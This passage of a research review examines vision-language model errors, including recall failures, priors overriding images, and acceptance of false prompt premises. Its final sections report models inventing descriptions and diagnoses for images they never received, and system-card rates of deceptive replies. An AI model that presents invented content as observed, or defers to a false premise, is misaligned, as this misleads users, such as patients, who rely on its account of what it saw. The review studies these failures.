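The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks because a probe could score well by detecting blur. All the damaged images had blur and noise, while the images of unknown entities were clean. Vo and colleagues warn that the result doesn't extend to natural problems such as odd angles, poor lighting or something blocking the view.

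Predicting whether the answer will be right is a more useful result. The best method that waits for the model to write its answer scored 56.2, and the probe beat it. But distinguishing facts the model doesn't know from facts it knows but can't recall barely worked, and that distinction determines whether the model needs new information or only a better question.

The published chance baselines for two of the decisions are puzzling. The baseline for the factual decision is 49.8, but a random ranking should score about 50 only when the two classes are equally large, and by the shares reported above, unrecallable facts make up between 17 and 36 per cent of the factual failures. The baseline for separating unknown entities from damaged images is 31.4, although Vo and colleagues say that they made those two groups equal in size. They may have balanced the factual groups for this test, or the two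 baselines may have been swapped. A probe on the visual token scored only 33.2 on the factual decision, which is hard to explain if chance is 49.8. If the true factual baseline is nearer 30, the best probe is more than 20 points above chance instead of about 4. Vo and colleagues describe the signal as weak but useful.

The separate probes, combined along the tree, predicted the outcome better than one classifier trained to choose among all five outcomes (49.2 against 41.2 on average). This supports testing recognition and recall separately, even though the individual labels are imperfect.

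### Matching the repair to the failure

If the labels identify real differences, each kind of failure should respond to its own remedy. Vo and colleagues let the probes choose a label for each question and then used GPT-5 to carry out the matching repair:

- For a damaged image, GPT-5 generated a clearer version of the picture.
- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 named the entity and described it in a sentence or two.
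- For an unrecallable fact, the original model named the entity, and GPT-5 put that name into the question without adding any facts.
- For an unknown fact, the original model again named the entity, and GPT-5 wrote one to three facts relevant to the question, without seeing the picture.

The original model then answered again. Its accuracy, in per cent, rose by 30.8 to 39.3 points:

| Model | PopVQA, before and after | iNaturalist, before and after |
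|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 31.0 → 63.9 | 10.1 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 31.5 → 62.3 | 4.8 → 39.6 |
| Qwen3 | 30.1 → 64.3 | 6.3 → 45.6 |
| Llama | 21.9 → 55.1 | 12.1 → 45.5 |

Much of this gain reflects GPT-5's knowledge. In most of the eight cases, the largest part came from the unknown-fact branch, where the facts GPT-5 supplied could contain the answer. The unknown-entity branch also adds outside knowledge by supplying a name. Only the repair for unrecallable facts relies entirely on the original model's knowledge, because that model has to produce both the name and the fact. Gains there are the best evidence that a model had the knowledge but failed to use it.

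The experiment also lacks a control to show whether sorting the errors helps. Vo and colleagues compared accuracy before and after the repairs, but they didn't test assigning repairs at random or giving GPT-5's facts for every question. The probes separate the two kinds of factual failure poorly, so supplying facts in both cases might work just as well.

Even after the repairs, the models got between 36 and 60 per cent of the questions wrong. One likely cause is that GPT-5 had to treat the name it received in both factual branches as correct, even when the original model had named the wrong entity.

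### Comparable tests of frontier models

Error breakdowns for the strongest models usually come from general reasoning benchmarks. According to *MMGist* (2026), 17.9 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were gaps in knowledge, 22.8 per cent were errors of perception and 41.5 per cent were faulty reasoning. *MMR-Life* (2026) examined 140 errors each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributed 17 per cent to knowledge, 12 per cent to perception and 32 per cent to reasoning. Many questions in these benchmarks need no knowledge of a particular entity. Both studies classify errors by inspecting them, which is weaker evidence of a cause than changing the input and seeing whether the answer improves.

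In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the input. In one part of their benchmark, the picture may show several people or things, and the question describes one by its appearance and asks for a fact about it. They tested each model with the picture alone, then with the entity's name, and then with both the name and the Wikipedia sentence that contains the answer.

| Model | Picture only | With name | With name and sentence |
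|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 57.8% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 34.7% | 68.6% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.8% | 77.0% | 88.9% |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplying the name removed about 71 per cent of the errors (28.2 of 39.8 points), and the sentence added only 1.5 points. The larger Qwen3.5 gained even less from the sentence, but the 9-billion-parameter version gained 16.4 points, so it more often lacked the fact even when it had the name. The test doesn't separate failed recognition from failed recall after recognition, because supplying the name fixes both.

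GPT-5.4's low score with the picture alone may partly reflect company policy. Many of the pictures show celebrities, and WorldVQA found that commercial models often refuse to name people. The attribution tree has no label for a model that recognises someone but refuses to name them.

When the missing fact is itself visual, such as what someone wore at a particular event, giving the model the entity's name barely helps. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57.0 per cent on such questions with the picture alone, 57.5 per cent with the name, and 86.4 per cent with evidence that included the relevant image. The model therefore appears to fail on these questions mostly because it does not know the fact, whereas on the earlier set it appears to fail mostly at identifying the entity.

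## Why does stored knowledge override what the image shows?

A model shown a picture of a dog with five legs may report four. This faithfulness error comes from a knowledge prior, the expectation from training that dogs have four legs. The model has recognised the animal and recalled a true fact about dogs, so better recognition or more knowledge would not prevent the mistake.

### When a prior helps

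Priors are useful because pictures are often unclear. If a blurred photograph seems to show a dog with three legs, the dog probably has four. Bayes' rule makes this precise by combining how common something is with how well it fits the evidence.

Suppose one dog in 1,000 has three legs, and 90 per cent of those dogs appear three-legged in a photograph. Suppose also that 20 per cent of four-legged dogs appear three-legged in blurred photographs, but only one in 100,000 does in sharp, unobstructed ones. If a dog appears to have three legs, the probability that it really does is

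blurred: (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.4%

sharp: (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.00001) ≈ 99%

The prior favors "four" for both photographs. Relying on it is sensible for the blurred one but an error for the sharp one, where clear evidence should have outweighed the prior.

How much weight the image should get also depends on how accurately the viewer can read it. A model that often miscounts legs in sharp pictures is in much the same position as a person looking at a blurred picture, so there would be some reason for it to rely on the usual number.

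### Extra legs and extra stripes

Ordinary photographs rarely show whether a model is using the image or its stored knowledge, because both give the same answer. *CDH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of pictures that conflict with common sense, criticizes standard tests for this. Researchers usually address the problem with counterfactual images, which are altered to contradict common knowledge.

VLMBias was the first large test to combine such images with neutral counting questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The researchers added a leg to animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to Sudoku boards, among other changes. They tested five leading models from early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. On 66 unaltered pictures, all five models identified every subject and gave the usual count for each. *Vision Language Models are Biased* reports a mean accuracy of 17.05 per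 cent on the altered pictures, with 75.70 per cent of answers matching the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

| Task | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animal legs | 2.12% |
| Rows and columns on game boards | 2.26% |
| Logos | 6.13% |
| Flags | 9.25% |
| Marks in a patterned grid | 22.44% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% |

The overall average overstates how well the models counted because it includes the optical illusions. These were yes/no questions, on which guessing scores 50 per cent, and half of the images were unaltered. The models averaged 11.4 per cent on the other six tasks.

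Some of these failures don't come from knowledge of the world. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so no model could have learned what they usually contain, but models often gave the number that would fit the surrounding cells instead of the correct one. Models also struggled with small details. Accuracy was 17.57 per cent for logos on shoes but 0.44 per cent for logos on cars, where the emblem takes up much less of the picture. People also made mistakes, scoring between about 45 and 96 per cent under a time limit.

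When the researchers removed or replaced the backgrounds, accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14 per cent, and the share of predicted wrong answers fell to 35.12 per cent. They conclude that the background prompts the model to give the usual answer. But Alam (2026) points out in *Beyond Perception Errors* that cutting out an object can also make its parts easier to count. Alam instead flipped the pictures upside down, which makes them less familiar but keeps all the detail. This raised accuracy only from 11.6 to 13.3 per cent across 14 models and four of the VLMBias tasks. Some of the 21-point gain therefore probably came from easier pictures, although the two studies used different models.

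### The same test in 2026

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in *CounterCount*. They had an image generator make ordinary pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears, and then edit each one to change the number of one part. People checked that the parts were clearly visible in all 554 pairs of pictures, and most of the counts were small. The 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four options that always included both the usual count and the altered one.

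The models averaged 91.6 per cent on the unaltered pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 per cent. Sonnet 5 had the highest model score on unaltered pictures, at 96.9 per cent, but got only 47.5 per cent of the altered ones right. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B reached 64.6 per cent on the altered pictures. These scores are for models answering without a chain of thought. Adding one raised accuracy by only 3.8 points in the four models tested with one.

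On altered pictures, 77 per cent of the models' errors were the usual count, compared with the third expected from random choices among the three wrong options. When models had to supply their own number, the usual count still made up about 74 per cent of errors (39.3 of 53.2 points), so the options don't explain the pattern.

The comparison somewhat favours people over the models. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, and if each person were right only 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98 per cent of the time. The participants had also passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect altered images. But telling the models that some images were digitally altered raised their average only to 53.8 per cent, so a lack of warning explains little of the gap between them and people.

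Models tested on CounterCount missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of pictures with parts removed and 22 to 36 per cent of those with parts added. This is possibly because legs and ears are often hidden in ordinary photographs, so not seeing one is weak evidence that it is missing, while a visible extra leg is stronger evidence that the count is unusual. Yet the models tested on VLMBias almost always missed an extra leg. Those pictures had only one extra leg, whereas CounterCount includes more obvious additions, such as a giraffe with five heads, and its models are newer.

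Models also seem more likely to give the usual count when the prior is stronger. They did so for 73 per cent of altered pictures of bugs but only 9 per cent of altered pictures of buildings. The prior is stronger for bugs because insects have six legs, whereas a cottage can have any number of chimneys. But some of the errors on bugs are probably ordinary counting failures, since their legs are thin and numerous. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69 per cent when the correct count was two to 20 per cent when it was seven or more.

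Model size alone does not reliably make the problem better or worse. Larger models did better in most of the families Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but not in Gemma 3. In VLMBias, however, the larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL gave the predicted wrong answer more often.

### What triggers the usual answer

The word "parrot" in a question might be enough to make a model answer "two legs". To test this, Alzahrani and colleagues replaced subjects' names with generic words such as "animal". Accuracy and the share of answers giving the usual count barely changed, so recognising the subject in the picture is enough to trigger the prior.

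The test identifies what triggers the model's stored knowledge, but not where the model learned it. A picture of a parrot can trigger a fact that the model learned from text, so the inference that the knowledge must come from the vision side of the model doesn't follow from the result.

If recognising the subject triggers the model's prior knowledge, making the subject harder to recognise should improve accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. The effect may be small because the parts often reveal the subject, as when a sharp, scaly leg suggests a bird.

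Alam found a larger effect from wording. The original VLMBias question already said "this animal", so Alam changed the rest of it, asking models to count the "visible legs in this image" and report them as "ITEMs". Similar changes to the other questions raised accuracy from 11.6 to 15.0 per cent. This doesn't contradict the result for parrots, because the new question not only hid a name but also directed the model to what was visible, which may be why it helped.

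Combining the new wording with upside-down pictures raised accuracy by 9.1 points to 20.7 per cent, while the gains from using each change separately add up to only 5.1 points. Perhaps a familiar picture and a familiar question can each prompt the usual answer, so changing only one leaves the other to prompt it. In VLMBias, writing the subject's name above each picture lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

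### Information that the model does not use

A model can answer "four" even when its internal representations contain information about the fifth leg. The VLMBias researchers tested this in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision by training probes to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. A probe on the vision encoder's output was right 95.26 per cent of the time, and one on the backbone's last layer 89.08 per cent. The model itself scored 49.71 per cent, no better than guessing, and answered "four" for 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals.

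They conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. But the backbone had only half a billion parameters, and it also struggled when there was no prior to mislead it. The model was right only 65.52 per cent of the time when asked to tell four plain rectangles from five, while the probes scored at least 98 per cent. Some of its errors with legs must therefore come from difficulty with counting. The probes may also have had an unfair advantage, since they were trained on thousands of pictures from the same image generator and could have learned to spot traces of the editing.

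Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, used a test less open to this objection. They trained a separate system to redraw each picture from the image vectors in the last layer of three small models. They trained it only on ordinary images, so it had no examples of animals with the wrong number of legs to copy. Even so, 93.4 to 97.8 per cent of the redrawn animals had the altered number of legs, although the three models had answered almost none of the questions about these pictures correctly.

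This is good evidence that the model retains information about the extra leg internally. It doesn't show that the model has counted the legs, because the vectors could preserve the shape and position of five legs without representing the number five. The model could still be miscounting the legs, rather than counting them correctly and then answering from prior knowledge.

Models may answer wrongly because they attend too little to the altered parts of the image. Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention from the last prompt token to the visual tokens covering those parts. Attention per token was 35.2 per cent higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL 8B, and 19.6 per cent higher in Gemma 3 4B. This is only a correlation, and conspicuous parts might both attract attention and be easier to count.

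They then increased the attention directly. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head gives every token a score z before converting the scores into shares of attention. In the heads that already focused most on the altered parts, the researchers changed the scores of the tokens there to

z′ = z + log α

with α set to 2 or 3. This multiplies the region's attention relative to everything else by α. If the region had 2 per cent of a head's attention, for example, setting α to 3 would raise its share to about 5.8 per cent. In some runs they also stopped these heads from attending to the rest of the image.

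Accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points in the 14 open-weight models, with gains ranging from 0.9 points in Gemma 4 31B to 5.8 in Qwen3-VL 8B. The change adds no new information, so these models must have had some evidence that they weren't using. But the gain is small compared with the 42-point drop between unaltered and altered pictures, even though people had marked where to look and the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model. Low attention to the right place, at least in the form tested, seems to explain only a small part of the failure.

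### When the picture wins

Colour is a clear exception to the pattern in these results, where priors, especially those learned from language, dominate what a model sees. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. The models usually said blue when asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, but they often also said blue when asked what colour strawberries usually are. Accuracy on this second kind of question was 92 to 96 per cent with ordinary pictures but only 18 to 56 per cent with recoloured ones.

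The researchers then switched off a small group of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of the total. This changed 68 to 96 per cent of the answers about an object's usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of the answers about its colour in the picture. They argue that models follow the image by default and need these heads to bring in stored knowledge.

The argument doesn't extend easily to pictures of five-legged dogs. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only cases where a model had answered both kinds of question correctly, which excluded any case where it had wrongly relied on prior knowledge over the picture. They had also identified the heads by comparing two questions about the same picture. When they instead compared two pictures with the same question, switching off the heads this identified changed up to 40.6 per cent of the answers about the picture, so those answers were not always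 so robust.

Li, Li and colleagues tested several properties with the same six models, telling them either to consider only the image or to ignore it. The models favoured stored knowledge for number, weight, and place or time, but the image for colour and size, so neither source dominates in general.

Differences in the quality of the evidence could explain part of this pattern. Colour usually covers a large area and appears in many visual tokens, while counting requires a model to find each part and keep a total. If a model's counts are unreliable, Bayes' rule implies that it should rely more on the prior, as in the example of the blurred dog. Another result from the study fits this explanation. Models told to follow the evidence did so 73.9 per cent of the time when a sentence stated the unusual fact, but only 45.7 per cent when a picture showed it. However, none of these experiments varied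 the clarity of the evidence and the strength of the prior separately, so the explanation remains untested.

### Objects that usually appear together

Models also have priors about which objects appear together. POPE's adversarial questions target the resulting errors, known as co-occurrence bias. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that captions containing invented objects tended to score higher on a measure of how often objects appear together in descriptions. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reported that a model often added people, cups or bottles to pictures of dining tables that had none.

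A model that reports four legs on the five-legged dog ignores something visible, whereas one that reports the imaginary cup adds something absent. Images with a part removed connect these two errors, since a model that reports four legs on a three-legged dog has invented a leg.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this bias by covering one object with a black patch in each of 500 photographs from the COCO collection and asking models whether the object was there. LLaVA-1.5 7B correctly answered "no" for only 49 per cent of the covered objects. Among Qwen2-VL models, the score fell from 94.2 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 64.2 per cent at 72 billion.

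Some of the wrong answers may have causes other than co-occurrence. The photographs came from data that developers commonly use for training, so a model might have memorized the original picture. It might also infer from the scene that the object is under the patch, which would be a reasonable guess even though the object isn't visible. The clearest evidence for co-occurrence comes from captions. When a picture contained a remote control, the model gave "TV" and "laptop" higher scores than other absent objects.

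As with the extra legs, the model had information that its answers didn't reflect. Probes on its internal values correctly detected whether the object was visible at least about 95 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were right 80.79 per cent of the time. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the final step, which turns internal values into words. The gap alone doesn't show that this step is at fault, because a probe trained for one question has an easier task than a model that must be able to answer any question.

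### From generated oddities to ordinary photographs

Researchers use generated pictures because natural ones usually match what the model learned in training, which makes it hard to tell whether an answer came from the picture or from stored knowledge. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) gives the example of camels, which photographs usually show in deserts. Finding two photographs of the same rabbit that differ only in its number of ears would be even harder than finding one of a camel somewhere else.

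Artificial images do not seem to be the main problem, because models did well on CounterCount's unaltered pictures, which also came from an image generator. The edits are still very unlike what people see in everyday life, though, and image generators have priors of their own. In VLMBias, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five.

*Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests models on pictures of rare but real scenes, which are closer to ordinary use. Its annotators wrote multiple-choice questions for which common sense suggests the wrong answer, such as what colour a black swan is. The 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5 scored only 42.9 and 44.6 per cent. Priors can therefore mislead at least small models about real scenes too. But the annotators designed the questions to cause this error, so the scores don't measure how often it happens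 with everyday photographs.

How often these errors occur depends mostly on how often images show something unusual. If one picture in 100 showed an unusual count and models made errors at the rates found in CounterCount, the overall error rate would rise only from 8.4 to 8.8 per cent (0.99 × 8.4 + 0.01 × 50.5), so a test on ordinary photographs would barely reveal the problem. But an inspector using the same model to find products with a missing or extra part would get the wrong count for about half of those products.

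## What happens when the question misleads or the image is missing?

A question can also create a false expectation. If a user uploads a photograph of three waterlilies and types "Describe the four waterlilies in the image", the model may describe a fourth flower that isn't there. This is a faithfulness error, like miscounting the legs of a five-legged dog, but the false number comes from the prompt rather than from training.

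Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They asked three models of about 7 billion parameters to count the objects in photographs, and kept only the photographs each model counted correctly. Then they asked the model to describe one to five more objects than the photograph showed. A model that repeated the false number had therefore already counted the objects correctly.

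With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true number. They accepted the prompt's false number in roughly 20 to 40 per cent of cases, mostly when it was wrong by only one. With more than four objects, they accepted the false number up to 80 or 90 per cent of the time, however large the exaggeration. In one example, a model described 59 cats in a picture of nine.

Some of this deference could be reasonable, because the models were less confident in their counts above four, but that doubt could not justify an answer of 59 cats. The probabilities a model gave when counting correlated moderately with whether it followed the prompt in Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37), but barely in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

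### Switching off the copying

To find the cause, Rudman and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with an average, which removed any information specific to the prompt. They ranked the heads by how often disabling them changed an answer from the prompted number to the true one, then disabled the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models.

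| Model | Followed the prompt, before and after | Gave the true count, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% → 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% → 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% → 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers reduced prompt-following by only 2 to 6 points. But not every prevented error became a correct answer, as the share of replies that gave neither number rose from 5–12 per cent to 19–26 per cent.

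Changing the same heads also affected how the models described colour. Given prompts such as "Describe the purple banana" with an image of a yellow banana, LLaVA-OneVision accepted the false colour 99 per cent of the time before the change and 5 per cent after it. The rate fell from 80 to 20 per cent in Qwen2-VL and from 85 to 45 per cent in Janus-Pro. The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on counting, so the colour results are better evidence of a general copying mechanism than the counting results are.

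In all three models, the most influential head was in the first layer. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision use different vision encoders but the same language model, and they share five of their top ten heads. This suggests that the copying comes mainly from the language model. Disabling the heads changed scores on two general benchmarks by less than two points, although Qwen2-VL became slightly worse at repeating a sentence when it was supposed to (96 per cent, down from 100). Larger models may work differently.

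### Poor eyesight or a leading question?

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, compared false premises with two other causes of invented objects, weak vision and knowledge of which objects usually appear together. Their benchmark, HalluScope, asks four kinds of question about each picture. For a baseball game with a bat but no cap, the questions are:

- whether there is a bat, which is present;
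- whether there is a statue, which is absent and unrelated to the scene;
- whether there is a baseball cap, which is absent but likely;
- what logo appears on the batter's cap, which the model can answer correctly only by rejecting the premise.

These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Likely absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
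| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

Qwen2.5-VL was wrong about 5 per cent of the time on the first two kinds of question. Its error rate rose by 14 percentage points when the question asked about a likely object, and by another 16 when the question assumed that the object was present. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate mostly because of prior knowledge and the wording of prompts, rather than poor visual perception.

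The benchmark probably understates how much weak vision contributes to errors. A model that recognised only "baseball game" could guess that there is a bat and no statue, so the first two columns don't require good vision. A model might also report a cap because it mistook a batting helmet for one, a vision error that the test counts as an effect of prior knowledge. Qwen2-VL's results may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used that model to settle doubtful cases when labelling the pictures.

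The effect of the false premise is clearer because the last two questions are about the same missing object in the same picture, though they still differ in form. A model can just answer "no" when asked if there is a cap, but to answer the question about the logo correctly, it has to correct the user without being asked. Newer models seem to do this more often. A Qwen3-VL model rejected 81.6 per cent of the false premises, about as many as Qwen2-VL did after Khayatan and colleagues trained it on such questions.

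Users can also press for an answer that the picture doesn't contain. For *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) generated 800 images with something missing, such as a badge with an illegible name, a clock with no readable time, or a scene without an expected object. They paired each image with five prompts, from a neutral question to a blunt demand, and tested nine open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters.

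Stronger pressure generally produced more invented answers, but several models invented the most at an intermediate level. The rate also varied by task. Some models almost never claimed that an absent object was present but often made up a name or a time. Under the strongest pressure, most models nearly always gave a time for an unreadable clock.

The exact rates that Jiang and colleagues report are unreliable. They give DeepSeek-VL's average as 52.2 per cent in one place and 61.8 per cent in another, and they contradict themselves about which model did best. For one Gemma 4 model, they report a mean of 2.05 per cent over the five levels with a standard deviation of 5.56, but five percentages with that mean can't have a standard deviation above about 4.6. Their automated check found that only 717 of the 800 images fully met the design.

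### Describing a picture that never arrived

A question about an image also assumes that there is one. If an upload fails or a program drops the attachment, the model receives only the words. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this situation by sending 200 questions without images. The questions covered 20 categories and included "What is the license plate number shown?"

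Gemini 3 Pro described the license plate as a Texas plate reading "BYR 3342" and estimated the size of a crowd at 98 people. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 heart muscle.

A model produces what Asadi and colleagues call a mirage when it describes an image it wasn't given, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. The leading models they tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers told the models to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", an instruction of a kind common in evaluations, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models.

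The measure is a little broader than the definition. A reply counted as a mirage unless GPT-5, acting as judge, flagged it as mentioning the missing image or expressing uncertainty, so even a bare answer that described nothing counted. The researchers accessed the models through developer interfaces. Mirages were less frequent in the ordinary chat products until the researchers added a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt.

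Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays and photographs of moles, 200 times each, without providing any images. Replies that named a disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The request for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged this, since people who ask for one often have something wrong with them. But a patient whose photograph failed to upload might use the same words.

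OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and tested its models on the questions alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 gave deceptive replies 87 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 9 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

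Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which came out four months later, gives separate results for prompts with strict and lenient rules about the form of the answer:

| Model | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 followed instead of declining to answer. This accounts for the difference between GPT-5.2's two scores, but not for why it invented answers more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules, or why the format made no difference to GPT-5.1.

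These rates apply only when an image is missing, which is probably rare. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found deception of any kind in 1.6 per cent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies, down from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1. But the tendency to answer without enough information may have persisted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for information that might be missing in a test of health conversations.

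The Stanford study also tested GPT-5, and found mirages far more often than the 9 per cent in OpenAI's test. The two tests used different questions and settings for how long the model reasoned. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 directly on missing images, which may have helped more with its own test than with the Stanford questions.

### How much of a score survives without pictures

Invented descriptions can accompany correct answers. Asadi and colleagues ran six established benchmarks without their images or videos and compared the results with normal scores:

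mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions without images, or 47.9 per cent. With images it scored 76.0 per cent, so its mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them, was about 63 per cent. Without images, the four models tested kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 per cent, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

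The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. These MMMU-Pro questions have four options, so a model choosing at random would get 25 per cent right. Measured against GPT-5.1's normal accuracy, that is a mirage score of 33 per cent. Subtracting 25 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracy figures lowers its mirage score to 45 per cent (22.9 / 51.0).

The same correction affects another of the study's claims, that adding the images always raised models' scores by less than they had scored without them. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9 on MMMU-Pro without the images, and adding them raised its score by 28.1 points. But only 22.9 of the 47.9 points were above chance, so the images contributed more than the text did.

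A model can answer a question about an image without using the image, by relying on the question's wording, general knowledge, patterns among the options, or benchmark data it has memorized. To test how well this could work, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On questions from the same benchmark that were left out of its training, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

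The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 similar questions. The text-only model can't see the X-rays, so its success means the benchmark's questions and options give away many of the answers. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

### Guessing and pretending

People who build benchmarks often look for such leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when told to guess. Within MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2.

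They infer that the model reasons cautiously from the text when told to guess, but when left to assume there is an image, it constructs a plausible one and uses hidden patterns that it otherwise wouldn't. Asking models to guess underestimates how many of a benchmark's questions can be answered without the images.

The claim about two ways of working is less secure. It rests on one model's answers, with no evidence from inside the model. The added instruction also changed the prompt in other ways, for example by asking for reasons. A simpler possibility is that an unaltered prompt looks more like the benchmark questions in the training data, making memorised answers easier to retrieve. In the study, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which hints at this.

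Asadi and colleagues also argue that a mirage differs from an ordinary hallucination. In their view, a hallucination adds false details to a real task, such as an extra object in a real photograph, while in a mirage the model invents the input and so changes the task itself. The model's final answer can be right even when it has invented the input.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't require a new category of error. Any reply that describes "the X-ray" implies that there is one, which is false when no image is present. Under the definition by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, one false claim makes the reply a hallucination, even if the diagnosis is correct. A mirage differs from other hallucinations in how hard it is to detect. A reader can catch an invented fountain by checking the photograph, but can't tell from a fluent description of an X-ray that the model never received the file.

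### Do models ignore the images they receive?

Accuracy without images measures how well models can answer from the questions alone, so these scores don't show that models barely use images. A student who could guess half the answers in an anatomy exam from the wording may still study the diagrams closely. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images.

Some of the researchers' own results show that models do use images. The researchers removed every MMMU-Pro question that GPT-5.1 or either of two Gemini models had answered correctly without its image, which left 428 questions. GPT-5.1 had got all of these wrong without the images, but it answered 67.1 per cent correctly with them. Guessing again would have got about a quarter right.

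On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, the same procedure left 240 questions. GPT-5.1 answered 15.4 per cent of them correctly with the images, below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing among the five options. The images seem to have helped little, although the filter makes the result look worse than it is. It discards questions whose wording points to the right answer and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one, so a model that gives any weight to the wording can score below chance.

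Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, searched two open models, Ovis2.5 2B and Qwen3-VL 32B, for internal signs that they ignored images they had received. They labelled a reply given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model instead replied that it needed the image. They then trained probes to tell the two kinds apart from the model's internal values while the image was present.

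Differences in subject matter could have made the label too easy to predict, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for rewordings that changed the label while the image stayed the same. On these pairs, simple probes of the models' internal values were right 57 to 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 45 to 67 per cent. The internal values therefore contain some information about the label beyond the wording of the replies, but in several cases not much.

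Another type of probe did much better, at up to 97 per cent. It used the difference between the model's internal values when run with and without the image. But the researchers had defined the labels by comparing the replies from those same two runs, so the probe's input contained much of what determined the label.

A more basic problem is that the label can be wrong. Suppose a model guesses "no fracture" without an X-ray, then examines the X-ray and correctly answers "no fracture" again. The second answer would be labeled mirage-like even though the model had used the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy and that their evidence is correlational.

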